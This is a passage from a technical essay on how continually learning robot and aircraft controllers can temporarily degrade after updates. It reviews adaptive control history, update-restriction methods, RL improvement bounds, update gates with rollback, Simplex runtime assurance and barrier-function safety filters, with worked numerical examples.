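Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger role. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and reproduced the drift and the dive. They claimed that a modern adaptive controller would have completed every X-15 flight safely, which goes well beyond their evidence. The 80% loss was an assumption, their simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin, and a better gain rule would not have corrected a misread display.

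The X-15 accident looks more like a burst. It was not a stability gap, because the MH-96 had no new task to learn. In thin air, the gain could probably climb a long way without causing a noticeable oscillation, but the same gain would be far too high in dense air. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That is modest reassurance, as few crewed vehicles have flown with such systems. NASA has not abandoned the idea. Its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15.

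### A neural network that learned in flight

In 2006 NASA tested neural networks that learned while helping to control a modified F-15 fighter. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes the aim as keeping a damaged aircraft controllable without first diagnosing the damage. A conventional controller calculated commands from a simplified model of the aircraft. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections and adjusted their weights whenever the aircraft's response differed enough from that of a reference model.

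The engineers simulated two kinds of damage. They made the aircraft less stable by altering the signal to its canards, the small wings near the front. They also froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control.

Several safeguards limited what the networks could do. Each weight had a maximum size, and dead zones blocked learning from small errors. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* gives a learning rule whose leak is proportional to the error, so the weights did not decay during smooth flight as the gain did in the worked burst. A "floating limiter" let the networks' commands change quickly within a narrow window and let the window move slowly. If a command stayed at the edge of the window for too long, or crossed a fixed outer limit, the system disengaged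 and the aircraft returned to its normal controller. The test team flew only manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70% of the design limit, although aileron loads sometimes reached 84%.

Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. These are their ratings for holding a precise position with the stabilator frozen:

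| Stabilator position | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | A | 3 | 3 |
| Normal setting | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network often made pitch control more responsive. In two cases, however, pilot B's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other, and the aircraft rocked from side to side in what engineers call a pilot-induced oscillation.

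Bomben and colleagues also recorded a temporary decline in handling on one flight. With the stabilator frozen at its normal setting, pilot A rated the tendency to oscillate at 3 without the network and at a worse 4 when the network was first on. After about 30 seconds of formation flying, the weights changed markedly, the handling improved and the rating returned to 3, which on this measure was no better than leaving the network off.

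Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking mainly to one weight in the pitch network, which fed rolling motion into pitch commands. Increasing a weight in the roll network would have cancelled the effect, and they found no apparent drawback to doing so. But that weight did not adjust, because the roll errors never exceeded the dead zone, the range of small errors the network ignores to avoid learning from noise. A smaller dead zone might have helped, but it would also have made the learner more sensitive.

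The pilots were learning too. Pilot A rated precise flying with the frozen stabilator at 5 on his first attempt without the network and at 3 on a later one. To hold position, he had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which linked pitch and roll in the data that trained the network. With two pilots and so few flights, nobody can cleanly separate the pilots' learning from the network's.

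Results were better with the altered canards. Pilot A's rating for oscillation in formation flight improved from 4 to 1, although pilot B's ratings were mixed. According to Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues later wrote that the first flights showed promise for handling damage that destabilised the aircraft, but little or no benefit when a control surface failed. The safeguards seem to have worked well, but the evidence that the learner itself helped was much weaker.

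### Robots that learn on the job today

Robots in 2025 and 2026 learn during operation mostly in research demonstrations, and they usually update a small part of the system while the rest stays fixed. Altawaitan and Atanasov's drone, Song and Kang's brace, and the walking robot with interchangeable arms all learned this way.

In *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026), a 38-gram drone flew a figure-of-eight course between two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A neural network with no prior training learned during the flight how the drone's real motion differed from a known physical model. The drone calculated commands 100 times a second but received a newly trained network only twice a second, so each version was used for about 50 commands. A drone flying at one metre per second would travel half a metre between updates.

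Pan and colleagues report that training delays had led to safety violations in an earlier method that also learned in flight. Their own system therefore uses the network's recent errors to estimate how wrong the network might be. It updates this estimate ten times a second and keeps the drone further from danger when the estimate is large. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the drone's behaviour changing smoothly. At 95% confidence, for example, the true error could exceed the estimate at up to one moment in 20, though not every such moment would lead to a collision.

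The results for the drone with the extra payload, the brace and the walking robot mainly compare performance with and without adaptation. None tracks the machine's success rate from one update to the next. The closest measurement is the seven seconds that the overloaded drone took to reach its correct height, which shows how long it was off course. To estimate λ(t), the arm's dangerous failure rate over time, engineers would need to record its success rate after every update.

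### How far the comparison with adaptive control holds

Adaptive controllers have few parameters and a known structure. In the example of Rohrs and colleagues, a few lines of algebra are enough to derive the dangerous gain, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could trace an aircraft's rocking to a single weight. Nobody can reliably analyze a network with millions of parameters this way, so the stability proofs of adaptive control don't carry over to deep networks. The failures of adaptive control are still a warning, because they occurred in systems that engineers understood far better.

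Persistent excitation is also much harder to achieve in a large network. A thousand measurements cannot test a million directions in parameter space, so many parameters could drift without affecting the current error. It is unclear how much this matters. Much of the drift may be harmless, because a network's parameters overlap in what they do, and a new movement may depend mostly on features that familiar movements have already tested.

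The comparison is closest for machines that update only the last layer of a network. If that layer is linear, as it commonly is, its output is a sum of fixed features multiplied by adjustable parameters, the form Tsakalis analysed. Repetitive walking could then leave the hip brace with parameters that suit one gait and fail on another. Replaying stored gaits in effect supplies the missing excitation. Adaptive control has a similar technique, concurrent learning, which reuses a window of past measurements. Pan and colleagues note that a longer window quickly slows the controller, because the calculation runs at every control step.

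Bursts and stability gaps also have different causes. A burst follows a period in which the data did not test some of the parameters, whereas a stability gap can occur even when the learner has all the old data. Bursts are more like forgetting, which can also go unnoticed until the old conditions return. More varied data would help with both, but would not necessarily prevent a stability gap.

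## How far the learning method can limit the drop

A learner that keeps all its old data can still get worse when a new task begins, so better replay alone will not solve the problem. Researchers have therefore restricted the direction of updates, their size or the layers they affect. Most of these methods reduced the drop in some experiments. Far fewer come with guarantees, and those guarantees tend to fail just after a task switch, when the drop occurs.

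### Restricting the direction of an update

Hess and colleagues combined replay with GEM's angle check. In the simplest version, when the gradient g of the combined loss points more than 90 degrees away from g_old, the gradient on stored examples, the learner replaces g with

g − [(g·g_old) / (g_old·g_old)] g_old

Projecting the new-data gradient g orthogonally to g_old, the gradient of the old loss, removes the part of g that would undo old learning. The old loss has no slope along the corrected direction, so a small enough step will not noticeably raise it. This guarantee does not extend to larger steps because it does not account for curvature, and it gives no protection when g_old is zero.

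In the earlier model with two parameters, the check does not limit the first step from (0, 0), because the old loss has no gradient there. With a learning rate of 0.01, that step raises both parameters to 0.1. The check then stops x from rising further while y continues to rise, and the old loss peaks at 0.005, about a twentieth of its peak without the check. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step raises x to 0.5 and the old loss to 0.125 before the check can take effect.

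Real networks benefited much less than this small model. When Hess and colleagues added the full GEM check to replay, the average minimum accuracy on rotated digits rose from 83.1% to 84.1%. On photographs in 20 broad categories, adding the check lowered it from 33.2% to 7.2%. In a timing test, the full check lengthened training from 59 to 252 seconds because it compares each update with every earlier task separately. The simpler version, which barely affected accuracy, added about two seconds.

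### Restricting the size of an update

Yoo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Proximal Replay*, shortened updates mainly in the directions that old examples use. For each layer of the network, their method records the inputs Z that the stored examples produce, then changes the layer's parameters Θ by

Θ_new = Θ − η P⁻¹ ∇L, where P = I + ω ZᵀZ

Here ω sets the strength of the restriction. If the stored examples have total squared strength s along a direction, the restriction divides the step in that direction by 1 + ωs, so directions absent from the examples keep the full step. On the arm, parameters that respond to carton features would change slowly, while those that respond only to iron fittings could change freely.

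The restriction shortened updates to about 55% of their original length on average. It tightened at task switches, although the learner received no signal marking them. The contribution from new data then fell to about a third of its original length, while the contribution from replay stayed fairly steady. Lowering the learning rate alone did not make the network's internal features as stable.

With every old example in storage, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 35.4% to 42.4%. Worst-case accuracy (WC-ACC) rose from 13.9% to 22.6%, still only about half the final level. On photographs whose subjects change gradually over the years, worst-case accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.3%, but on a third collection it rose only from 22.9% to 24.4%. The modified step is provably never longer than the original one at the same learning rate, but this does not guarantee a minimum accuracy.

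The standard version took about four times as long to run as plain replay. Recalculating P less often and from fewer examples cut this to 1.3 times, and lowered final accuracy from 33.3% to 32.7%.

A November 2026 successor limits the total distance that the parameters may move during a task. Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, save the parameters θ* from the end of the previous task and set a distance budget τ. They add a pull towards θ* to each gradient:

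∇L + 2λ(θ − θ*)

The strength λ grows while the distance exceeds the budget and decays once the parameters are safely back inside it.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound for classifiers that compare an image's features with a description of each category. Suppose that moving the parameters by a distance D changes every category's score by at most C × D. The correct category's lead over a rival then shrinks by at most 2 × C × D, because its score can fall by C × D while the rival's rises by the same amount. With C = 2 and D = 0.05, for example, any image with a lead above 0.2 keeps its correct label.

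A bound on performance during learning would be very useful in an assurance case, but this one, 2Cτ, has two serious gaps. C has to hold for every possible input, but Li and colleagues estimated it from sample measurements. Training also overshoots the budget just after a switch, so the bound doesn't cover the most dangerous period. A stricter version that forces the parameters back inside the budget would close the second gap, but it was less accurate at every budget they tried.

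The method still works well in practice. On a stream of 100 tasks with no stored images, a pre-trained network ended at 73.1% accuracy, compared with 0.7% when trained with Adam and 79.9% when trained on all the tasks together. However, these figures measure only lasting forgetting.

Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues let updates grow when the network is uncertain by multiplying its weights by a gain g, which rises when the outputs are spread over many categories and then decays. A higher gain makes the effective step g² times as long. They argue that it also makes the old loss less sensitive to the change, and they measured less growth in curvature after a switch on the split digits. The next table gives the average drop relative to accuracy before each switch, with full access to old data.

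| Images | Momentum | Plain gradient descent | Variable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, new categories | 27% | 3% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, new categories | 43% | 24% | 13% |
| Mini-ImageNet, new categories | 41% | 33% | 30% |
| Digits, new rotations | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, same broad categories | 23% | 24% | 22% |

The last two rows are probably closest to the arm, which does the same job with different products. In those rows, variable gain hardly reduced the drop compared with plain gradient descent, but gave slightly better final accuracy. The method does not guarantee a limit on the size of the drop.

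Choosing training data more carefully may also help. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that selecting training examples by their gradients reduced the largest drop in a language model's mathematics score from 32.5 to 5.6 percentage points. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a test of learning from biomedical text, found that replay and separate parameters for each task tended to reduce drops more than penalties such as EWC, though the results depended on task order. Both papers compare performance between training stages, so they may have missed deeper drops within a stage.

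### Changing the output layer

The nearest-average classifier of Łapacz and colleagues also works without access to all the old data. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, with 2,000 stored photographs, it reduced the relative drop from 54% to 24% and raised final accuracy from 25.5% to 35.2%. It needs no extra training, but the category averages must be recomputed as the features change. When the network trained on all the old data, the classifier improved stability only slightly. It also can't be applied directly to the arm, because the arm's outputs are motor commands rather than categories.

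In *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Harun and Kanan (2024) combined four changes to the learning method. They set the output weights for each new category from its average features, softened the training targets, and froze the output weights of old categories. In the hidden layers, they trained only small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They then took a network that already recognised 1,000 categories and taught it 365 more in five rounds.

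The stability score is the average shortfall on old categories during training, relative to a network trained on everything together. Over six task orders, the method reduced it from 2.0% with ordinary replay to 0.1%. The network was also 61.8% more efficient in the number of updates it needed to learn new categories. Much of this gain probably came from better starting weights, which on their own reduced the shortfall on new categories from 39% to 10%.

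This is the best evidence that a smaller drop need not mean slower learning. But the score averages tests taken every 50 updates over each round of 600, so a short, deep drop might not show. The method also needs a network that is already well trained. A comparable approach for the arm might be to start each new product with the grip for the most similar known product.

### Guarantees for a learned controller

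Reinforcement learning has more direct guarantees, which limit how much an update can reduce the expected reward. A policy π is the rule by which the learner picks actions. Its return J(π) is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return from taking action a once in state s and then following π as before.

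Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, based their method on an exact formula for the difference between two policies:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The average here covers the states that the new policy π′ visits, but the learner only has data from the old one. Their method, conservative policy iteration, therefore follows the new policy with a small probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. A standard form of the resulting guarantee is

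J(mixture) − J(π) ≥ αĀ/(1 − γ) − 2α²γε/(1 − γ)²

Ā is the new policy's average advantage in states that the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of its average advantage in any single state. The first term estimates the gain, and the second allows for the mixture reaching unfamiliar states. If Ā is positive, any small enough α gives an improvement, and the guaranteed improvement is largest at α = (1 − γ)Ā/(4γε).

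This step is usually too small to be useful. Suppose the arm makes 100 decisions a second, earns at most one unit of reward for each, and has γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of about one second. With Ā = 0.1 and ε = 1, the best α is about 0.00025, so the arm uses the new policy for one decision in 4,000. The guaranteed improvement is 0.0013 units of return, out of a maximum of 100. If α stayed the same, replacing 99% of the old policy would take about 18,000 updates, or two centuries at one update per 100 hours. A ten-second horizon would make the step ten times smaller.

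Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to policies that change directly instead of by mixing. They measure the change by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities. The return could then fall below the estimate by up to

4γε/(1 − γ)² × (largest KL divergence in any state)

where ε is now the largest advantage of any single action. With the same values of γ and ε, the multiplier is 39,600. In their experiments, Schulman and colleagues limited the average divergence to 0.01. Even if that limit held in every state, the formula would allow a shortfall of 396 on a return that can't exceed 100. Keeping the possible shortfall to one unit would require a limit about 400 times tighter. Trust-region methods often learn steadily in practice, but at usable step sizes the formula doesn't guarantee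 it.

Even a tight bound on total return would not rule out a stability gap, because the total can rise while performance on one product falls. Each product would need its own bound. None of the four algorithms that Pusch and colleagues tested uses a trust region, so their experiments do not show whether a trust region would reduce the drop.

### Why a limit on expected cost is not enough

Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from reward by giving the learner a second signal, called a cost. For the arm, the cost might be one unit per dangerous contact. The learner maximises its return while keeping the expected discounted cost J_C below a limit d.

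Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with a trust region. Each update looks for the best estimated return among policies that stay within the region and appear to satisfy the cost limit. If no such policy exists, the update only tries to reduce the cost. In theory, when each update solves this problem exactly from a policy that satisfies the limit, the new policy satisfies

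J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)²

where δ is the limit on KL divergence and ε_C is the largest average change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.001, the extra term is 1.4. If the intended limit were 0.01 dangerous contacts, the guarantee would allow about 140 times as many. The real algorithm also relies on approximations and samples, so it may not achieve even this.

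An arm that meets the limit exactly can still cause rare, severe accidents. Suppose engineers allow an average cost of one unit per shift. One arm bumps a worker lightly on every shift, at a cost of one unit. Another works perfectly for 999 shifts in 1,000 and causes an accident costing 1,000 units on the other. Both meet the limit, and treating them as equal would be reasonable if 1,000 units were 1,000 times as bad as one. But a convenient measure of cost, such as contact force, may not match harm so closely.

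Sampling makes the problem worse. If the second arm learns from batches of 100 shifts, about 90% of batches will contain no accident. From those batches, the learner would estimate the expected harm from accidents as zero and could take more risk to earn more reward. Discounting can also give too little weight to later accidents. With γ = 0.99 and 100 decisions a second, a collision ten seconds ahead gets only 0.004% of the weight of an immediate one. A limit on CVaR gives severe accidents more weight, but estimating CVaR still requires examples of them, either real or realistically simulated.

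### When slow learning is the greater danger

A learner can avoid a drop by learning very little. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues saw this when they disabled parts of their variable-gain method. Holding the gain constant, or letting it respond only to the current batch, kept drops small but slowed the learning of new tasks. Applying the full response to the learning rate instead of the gain improved learning but caused the largest drops.

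Slow learning is dangerous when the change is itself a fault. Suppose a failing motor raises the arm's dangerous failure rate to 10⁻³ per hour until the controller adapts. A fast learner adapts in ten minutes, but its rate is 3 × 10⁻³ per hour in the meantime. A cautious learner has no drop, but takes five hours to bring the rate steadily down to almost zero. The expected failures are

Fast: 1/6 × 3 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁴

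Cautious: 5 × ½ × 10⁻³ = 2.5 × 10⁻³

In this case, the cautious learner is five times as dangerous as the fast one. But after a harmless change of product, the fast learner would still have its drop, while the cautious one would add almost no risk. If its drop were the same in both cases, the fast learner would be safer overall only when more than one in five updates were made in response to such a fault.

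Fixing a limit on change means making this choice in advance. Li and colleagues set STABLE's distance budget once, from the first task. If a broken motor required a change beyond that budget, the method would pull the parameters more strongly towards their old values, which would no longer be suitable. The F-15's dead zone also blocked a useful correction.

Engineers could allow larger updates after a confirmed fault and smaller ones after a change of product, if the machine can distinguish between them.

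## How to keep a drop away from the actuators

No learning method yet guarantees that performance stays high throughout an update. Engineers can instead let the learner get worse and keep its bad commands from reaching the motors. They can train a separate copy and test it before use, keep a simpler controller as a backup, or correct each command before it is sent.

### One copy learns while another acts

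The arm could run two copies of its network, a frozen one that drives the motors and another that trains on recorded data. Before the trained copy takes over, it must pass an update gate, a test of whether the changed model is fit to control the machine. The arm also keeps the old parameters so that it can return to them later, which engineers call rollback. With this design, the stability gap occurs in the copy that isn't driving the motors. For the arm with the ten-minute drop, nearly 99% of expected failures happened during drops, so a reliable gate would prevent almost all of them.

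*Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) tested a gate on simulated robots that trained themselves, starting with a poor training program. Over six rounds on one set of tasks, the average success rate fell by 2.20 percentage points with the gate and by 13.80 without it. The gate blocked harmful updates but did not improve the training.

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that retrains its movement policy on its own successful movements. The robot tries each new version on its next tasks and adopts it only if the targeted skills improve and older ones don't get clearly worse. Average success on ten simulated tasks was 64.8% with a frozen policy, 65.8% with retraining on a fixed schedule and no test, and 73.8% with the full system. On three real tasks, success rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. The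 full system also chose when to train, so the test may not account for all of the improvement. The test also takes place on the job, and the old policy is used again only after the new one has failed. That is acceptable when failure means a dropped block, but new policies for an arm that works near people should be tested first in simulation or behind a fence.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, compared a gate with rollback on a simulated two-armed robot. They damaged 12 updates by adding noise to the parameters. The gate ran the old and new versions for 30 trials each and rejected the new one if its reward was more than 10% lower. It stopped all 12 damaged updates, as was almost certain to happen because each one lowered the reward by at least 16%. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged updates, though some of those may have been worse than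 the old version.

With rollback, the robot adopted every update and reverted it if performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. This caught nine of the 12 drops. The three it missed were all in one of the four runs, where performance stayed within the 15% limit. Even when rollback worked, the robot had already performed badly for a while. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that rollback restores only the software and cannot undo a crushed object or a damaged gripper. Rollback is therefore useful as a second defence behind a gate, but is a poor substitute for one.

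Separation also limits the training data. The training copy never acts, so it learns from movements that another controller chose, and the records contain little information about situations that only its own movements would create.

### What a gate can promise

A gate accepts or rejects a candidate based on a limited number of trials, so it will sometimes be wrong. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, the user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the current policy's estimated performance as the minimum. If the arm's current controller handles 92% of items, a candidate with an estimate of 94% but a lower confidence bound of 91% would not yet replace it.

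The guarantee weakens as updates accumulate. The original paper gave the total chance of error over k updates as at most 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, which leaves no guarantee. To keep the total below 5% over a year of 88 updates, the arm would need a δ of about 0.06% per update, which would require far more test data.

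Small losses can also add up even when the gate makes no errors. If the gate allows each new version to be up to one percentage point worse with cartons than the version before it, twenty updates could lower performance by 20 points even though every one of them passed. *TAME* (2026), a study of self-improving AI systems, proves that losses accumulate this way when a system has several goals and the test compares each version only with its predecessor. A sensible remedy is to also compare every candidate with a fixed reference, such as the version that engineers first approved.

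A strict gate may approve nothing. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) sent the same stream of updates through two gates in a simulated pushing task. One used a confidence bound based on the full range of possible scores and approved no updates. The other ran the old and new versions on matched trials and counted only the cases where their results differed. With 2,000 trials per stage, it approved 31.6% of the updates.

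A rough calculation explains the difference. If two controllers behave identically in 2,000 trials, a standard range-based bound with 95% confidence can rule out only a fall of more than about 5.5 percentage points, while the matched test can rule out one of more than about 0.15 points. But in separate runs, a learner that used replay and adopted every update learned better than with either gate. Failed pushes in a simulation hurt nobody, so this result doesn't justify removing the arm's gate, but it suggests that gating can hold back learning.

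### Deploy, reject or abstain

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) built a gate that can also abstain, and tested it on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. Each controller runs under various amounts of sensor noise, delay and drift, and gets a score based on how often it breaks safety limits, how bad its worst 5% of results are and how long it takes to recover. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure, and a controller is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions it is expected to meet.

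The tests concentrate on conditions near the border between success and failure, so each controller needs about 152 simulated runs. A small network then estimates the controller's probability of failure, p. To allow for mistakes, the gate adds a margin q, which depends on how far the network underestimated the risk for 500 other controllers. The rule is:

- Deploy if p + q ≤ 0.05
- Reject if p > 0.05
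- Abstain otherwise

If q were 0.02, the gate would deploy a controller with p = 0.02, abstain on one with p = 0.04 and reject one with p = 0.07. When the gate abstains, a conventional controller runs the process.

Of the controllers the gate approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The gate reached a decision in 88.6% of cases and abstained in the rest. When it could not abstain, 16.4% of its approvals were unsafe. These are good results for a single decision, but an arm that adopted 88 updates a year at the same error rate would still receive about four unsafe versions.

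The theoretical guarantee, which limits the chance of approving an unsafe controller to 10%, may not apply to a continual learner. It assumes that the new controller is statistically interchangeable with the 500 used to set the margin. Jang and colleagues list training on changing data as a violation of this assumption, and a continual learner trains mostly on such data. The gate also depends on a correct description of the working conditions. When conditions differed by 30% from that description, 19.4% of approvals were unsafe. Regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2%.

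### A simpler controller in reserve

A gate tests a controller before it acts, and runtime assurance protects the machine while the controller is acting. A trusted monitor overrides the untrusted controller, or replaces it with a simpler one, when the machine nears a safety limit. The classic form is the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller for normal work, a simple fallback and a decision module that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority, not verifying that controller. This suits a continual learner because the parts that keep people safe can stay frozen while the learner changes.

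*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the machine safe from that state onward. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the machine leaves the recoverable states, with a margin for how far the machine could move before the fallback takes over.

The arm's stopping distance of ten centimetres at one metre per second assumes that the brakes respond at once. Suppose that 30 milliseconds pass between the monitor's measurement and the brakes' response. In that time, a faulty learner could accelerate the arm towards the worker at five metres per second squared, the same rate at which the brakes can slow it. The arm would travel 3.2 centimetres, reach 1.15 metres per second and need another 13.2 centimetres to stop. The monitor therefore has to act when the worker is about 16.5 centimetres away.

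US Air Force F-16s already carry a system of this kind, which takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its fallback as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The pilot gets control back once the flight path is clear of terrain. This case is favourable because the hazard is easy to define and the same manoeuvre works repeatedly.

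The standards body ASTM published requirements for such systems in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It wrote them mainly for drones, but they apply just as well to the arm. The right-hand column below gives examples of how each part could fail during a drop.

| Part | What it must do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Check continuously, and detect that the machine is going to leave its safe state | The drop affects something that nobody chose to monitor |
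| Switch | Obey only the monitor, pass on exactly one source of commands, and cause no harmful jolt | The handover comes in mid-swing and shakes the load loose |
| Fallback | Use only trusted data, have a command ready when needed, and keep the machine within its limits | The learner has already put the machine in a state the fallback cannot handle |

ASTM also requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and to use the system only where the monitor and the fallback both work. If the arm's monitor can detect people only in good light, and its fallback can stop only loads below ten kilograms, the protection covers only loads below that weight in good light.

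The monitor and fallback need reliable computers of their own. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and its guarantee fails if the fallback or decision module doesn't run correctly. If an arm trained its network on the monitor's processor, an update could delay the monitor when a drop is most likely.

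The fallback doesn't always have to be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

Returning control to the learner needs more care than taking it away. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module switches back when the system is safe and stable. An arm that has just stopped is both, but its network's performance may still be at the lowest point of a drop. The network would then regain control, fail and lose it again. ASTM advises designers to prevent such frequent switching. For a continual learner, the simplest way is to make the network pass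 the update gate again before it regains control.

### How late an alarm can come

A monitor that counts failures can act only after some have happened. Suppose the arm's monitor raises an alarm after three mishandled items. If the arm mishandles 20% of items during a drop, the alarm comes after an average of 3/0.2 = 15 cycles, or a minute and a half at ten items a minute. About one time in five, it takes more than 20 cycles.

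Raising the alarm at the first failure would be faster, but an arm that normally mishandles 1% of items would then stop about every ten minutes. Requiring three failures within 20 cycles avoids most false alarms, since only about one in 1,000 groups of 20 cycles would contain that many by chance. But if the failure rate rose only to 5%, fewer than one group in ten would trigger the alarm.

Counting failures is an acceptable way to detect a drop in performance when the failures are crushed cartons, but not when they are injured workers, because the count rises only after the harm has occurred. A safety monitor should therefore use quantities that change before any harm occurs, such as a robot arm's speed and its distance from a worker's hand. A failure count is still useful for deciding when to roll back an update.

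### Filters that correct each command

A switch replaces the learner's commands completely. A safety filter changes them only as much as necessary. Let h measure how far the machine is from a safety limit, so that h is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. A control barrier function is an h for which some available command always satisfies

h′ ≥ −αh

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. If the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so a machine that starts out safe stays safe.

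For example, a cart is moving at speed v towards a wall 0.1 metres away, with α = 2 per second. Here h is the distance to the wall, so h′ = −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −0.2, so v can be at most 0.2 metres per second. If the learner requests 1 metre per second, the filter cuts it to 0.2, however badly the learner has been trained. The permitted speed falls as the cart gets closer, and after one second the cart is still 1.4 centimetres from the wall.

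The example assumes the cart can change speed instantly. A cart moving at 1 metre per second, with brakes like the arm's, would travel 9.6 centimetres while slowing to 0.2 metres per second, leaving only four millimetres. For a machine with inertia, the barrier must depend on speed as well as distance.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used such a filter to train a controller, and penalized the learner whenever the filter corrected it so that it would learn to choose safe actions by itself. They compared four ways of training in a simple simulation where a moving point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

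| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The learner that trained with the filter alone came to depend on it, and once it was removed did worse than a learner trained without any protection. A filter can therefore hide how unsafe a controller has become, so engineers should record how often the filter intervenes and treat a sudden rise after an update as a warning.

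Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with both the filter and the penalty. With no filter running, the real robot steered around obstacles even when its commands would have caused a collision. It climbed steps 30 centimetres high, on which an ordinary controller stumbled. The researchers report these runs as demonstrations, without success rates. The robot's controller was frozen during the runs, but a continual learner should keep its filter on because a later update could erase the caution it had learned.

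### When the filter has the wrong information

The filter depends on an accurate measurement of h. Suppose a learned vision system supplies the cart's position, and during a drop it overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.15 metres. When the cart is 0.1 metres away, the filter uses an estimate of 0.25 metres and permits a speed of 0.5 metres per second. About a quarter of a second later, the cart hits the wall at 0.3 metres per second, even though it satisfied the barrier condition the whole time according to the faulty estimate.

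A separate distance sensor that bypasses the learner is a better solution than subtracting 0.15 metres from every estimate. The subtraction would prevent this crash, but if the system erred by the same amount in the other direction, the cart would stop 30 centimetres short of the wall. Engineers would also have to know the largest error that could occur during a drop, and they usually don't. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise applies the Simplex idea to perception, where a learned system and a safety system can cooperate.

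ASTM requires designers to check incoming data against known models of behaviour. This check would catch a wall that seemed to jump 15 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, because the cart would have to be moving at 15 metres per second. It could miss an error that grew slowly.

Filters also need a model of how the machine responds to commands, and that model may have to change too. Pan and colleagues, whose small drone learned the effect of wind during flight, measured how often it came closer to an obstacle than the filter should have allowed. With a cautious fixed rule, the drone broke the limit 0.06% of the time and stayed an average of 27 centimetres outside it. With the filter that learned in flight, the average distance fell to 16 centimetres and the drone broke the limit 0.38% of the time. When learning began with less data, the drone broke the limit 1.43% of the time and came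 roughly 12 centimetres too close. With older adaptive filters, it broke the limit more than half the time.

This is good progress, but the filter is now a continual learner too. In simulation, it underestimated its own error for about the first ten seconds, until it had collected enough data, so the protection was weakest when the learner had learned the least.

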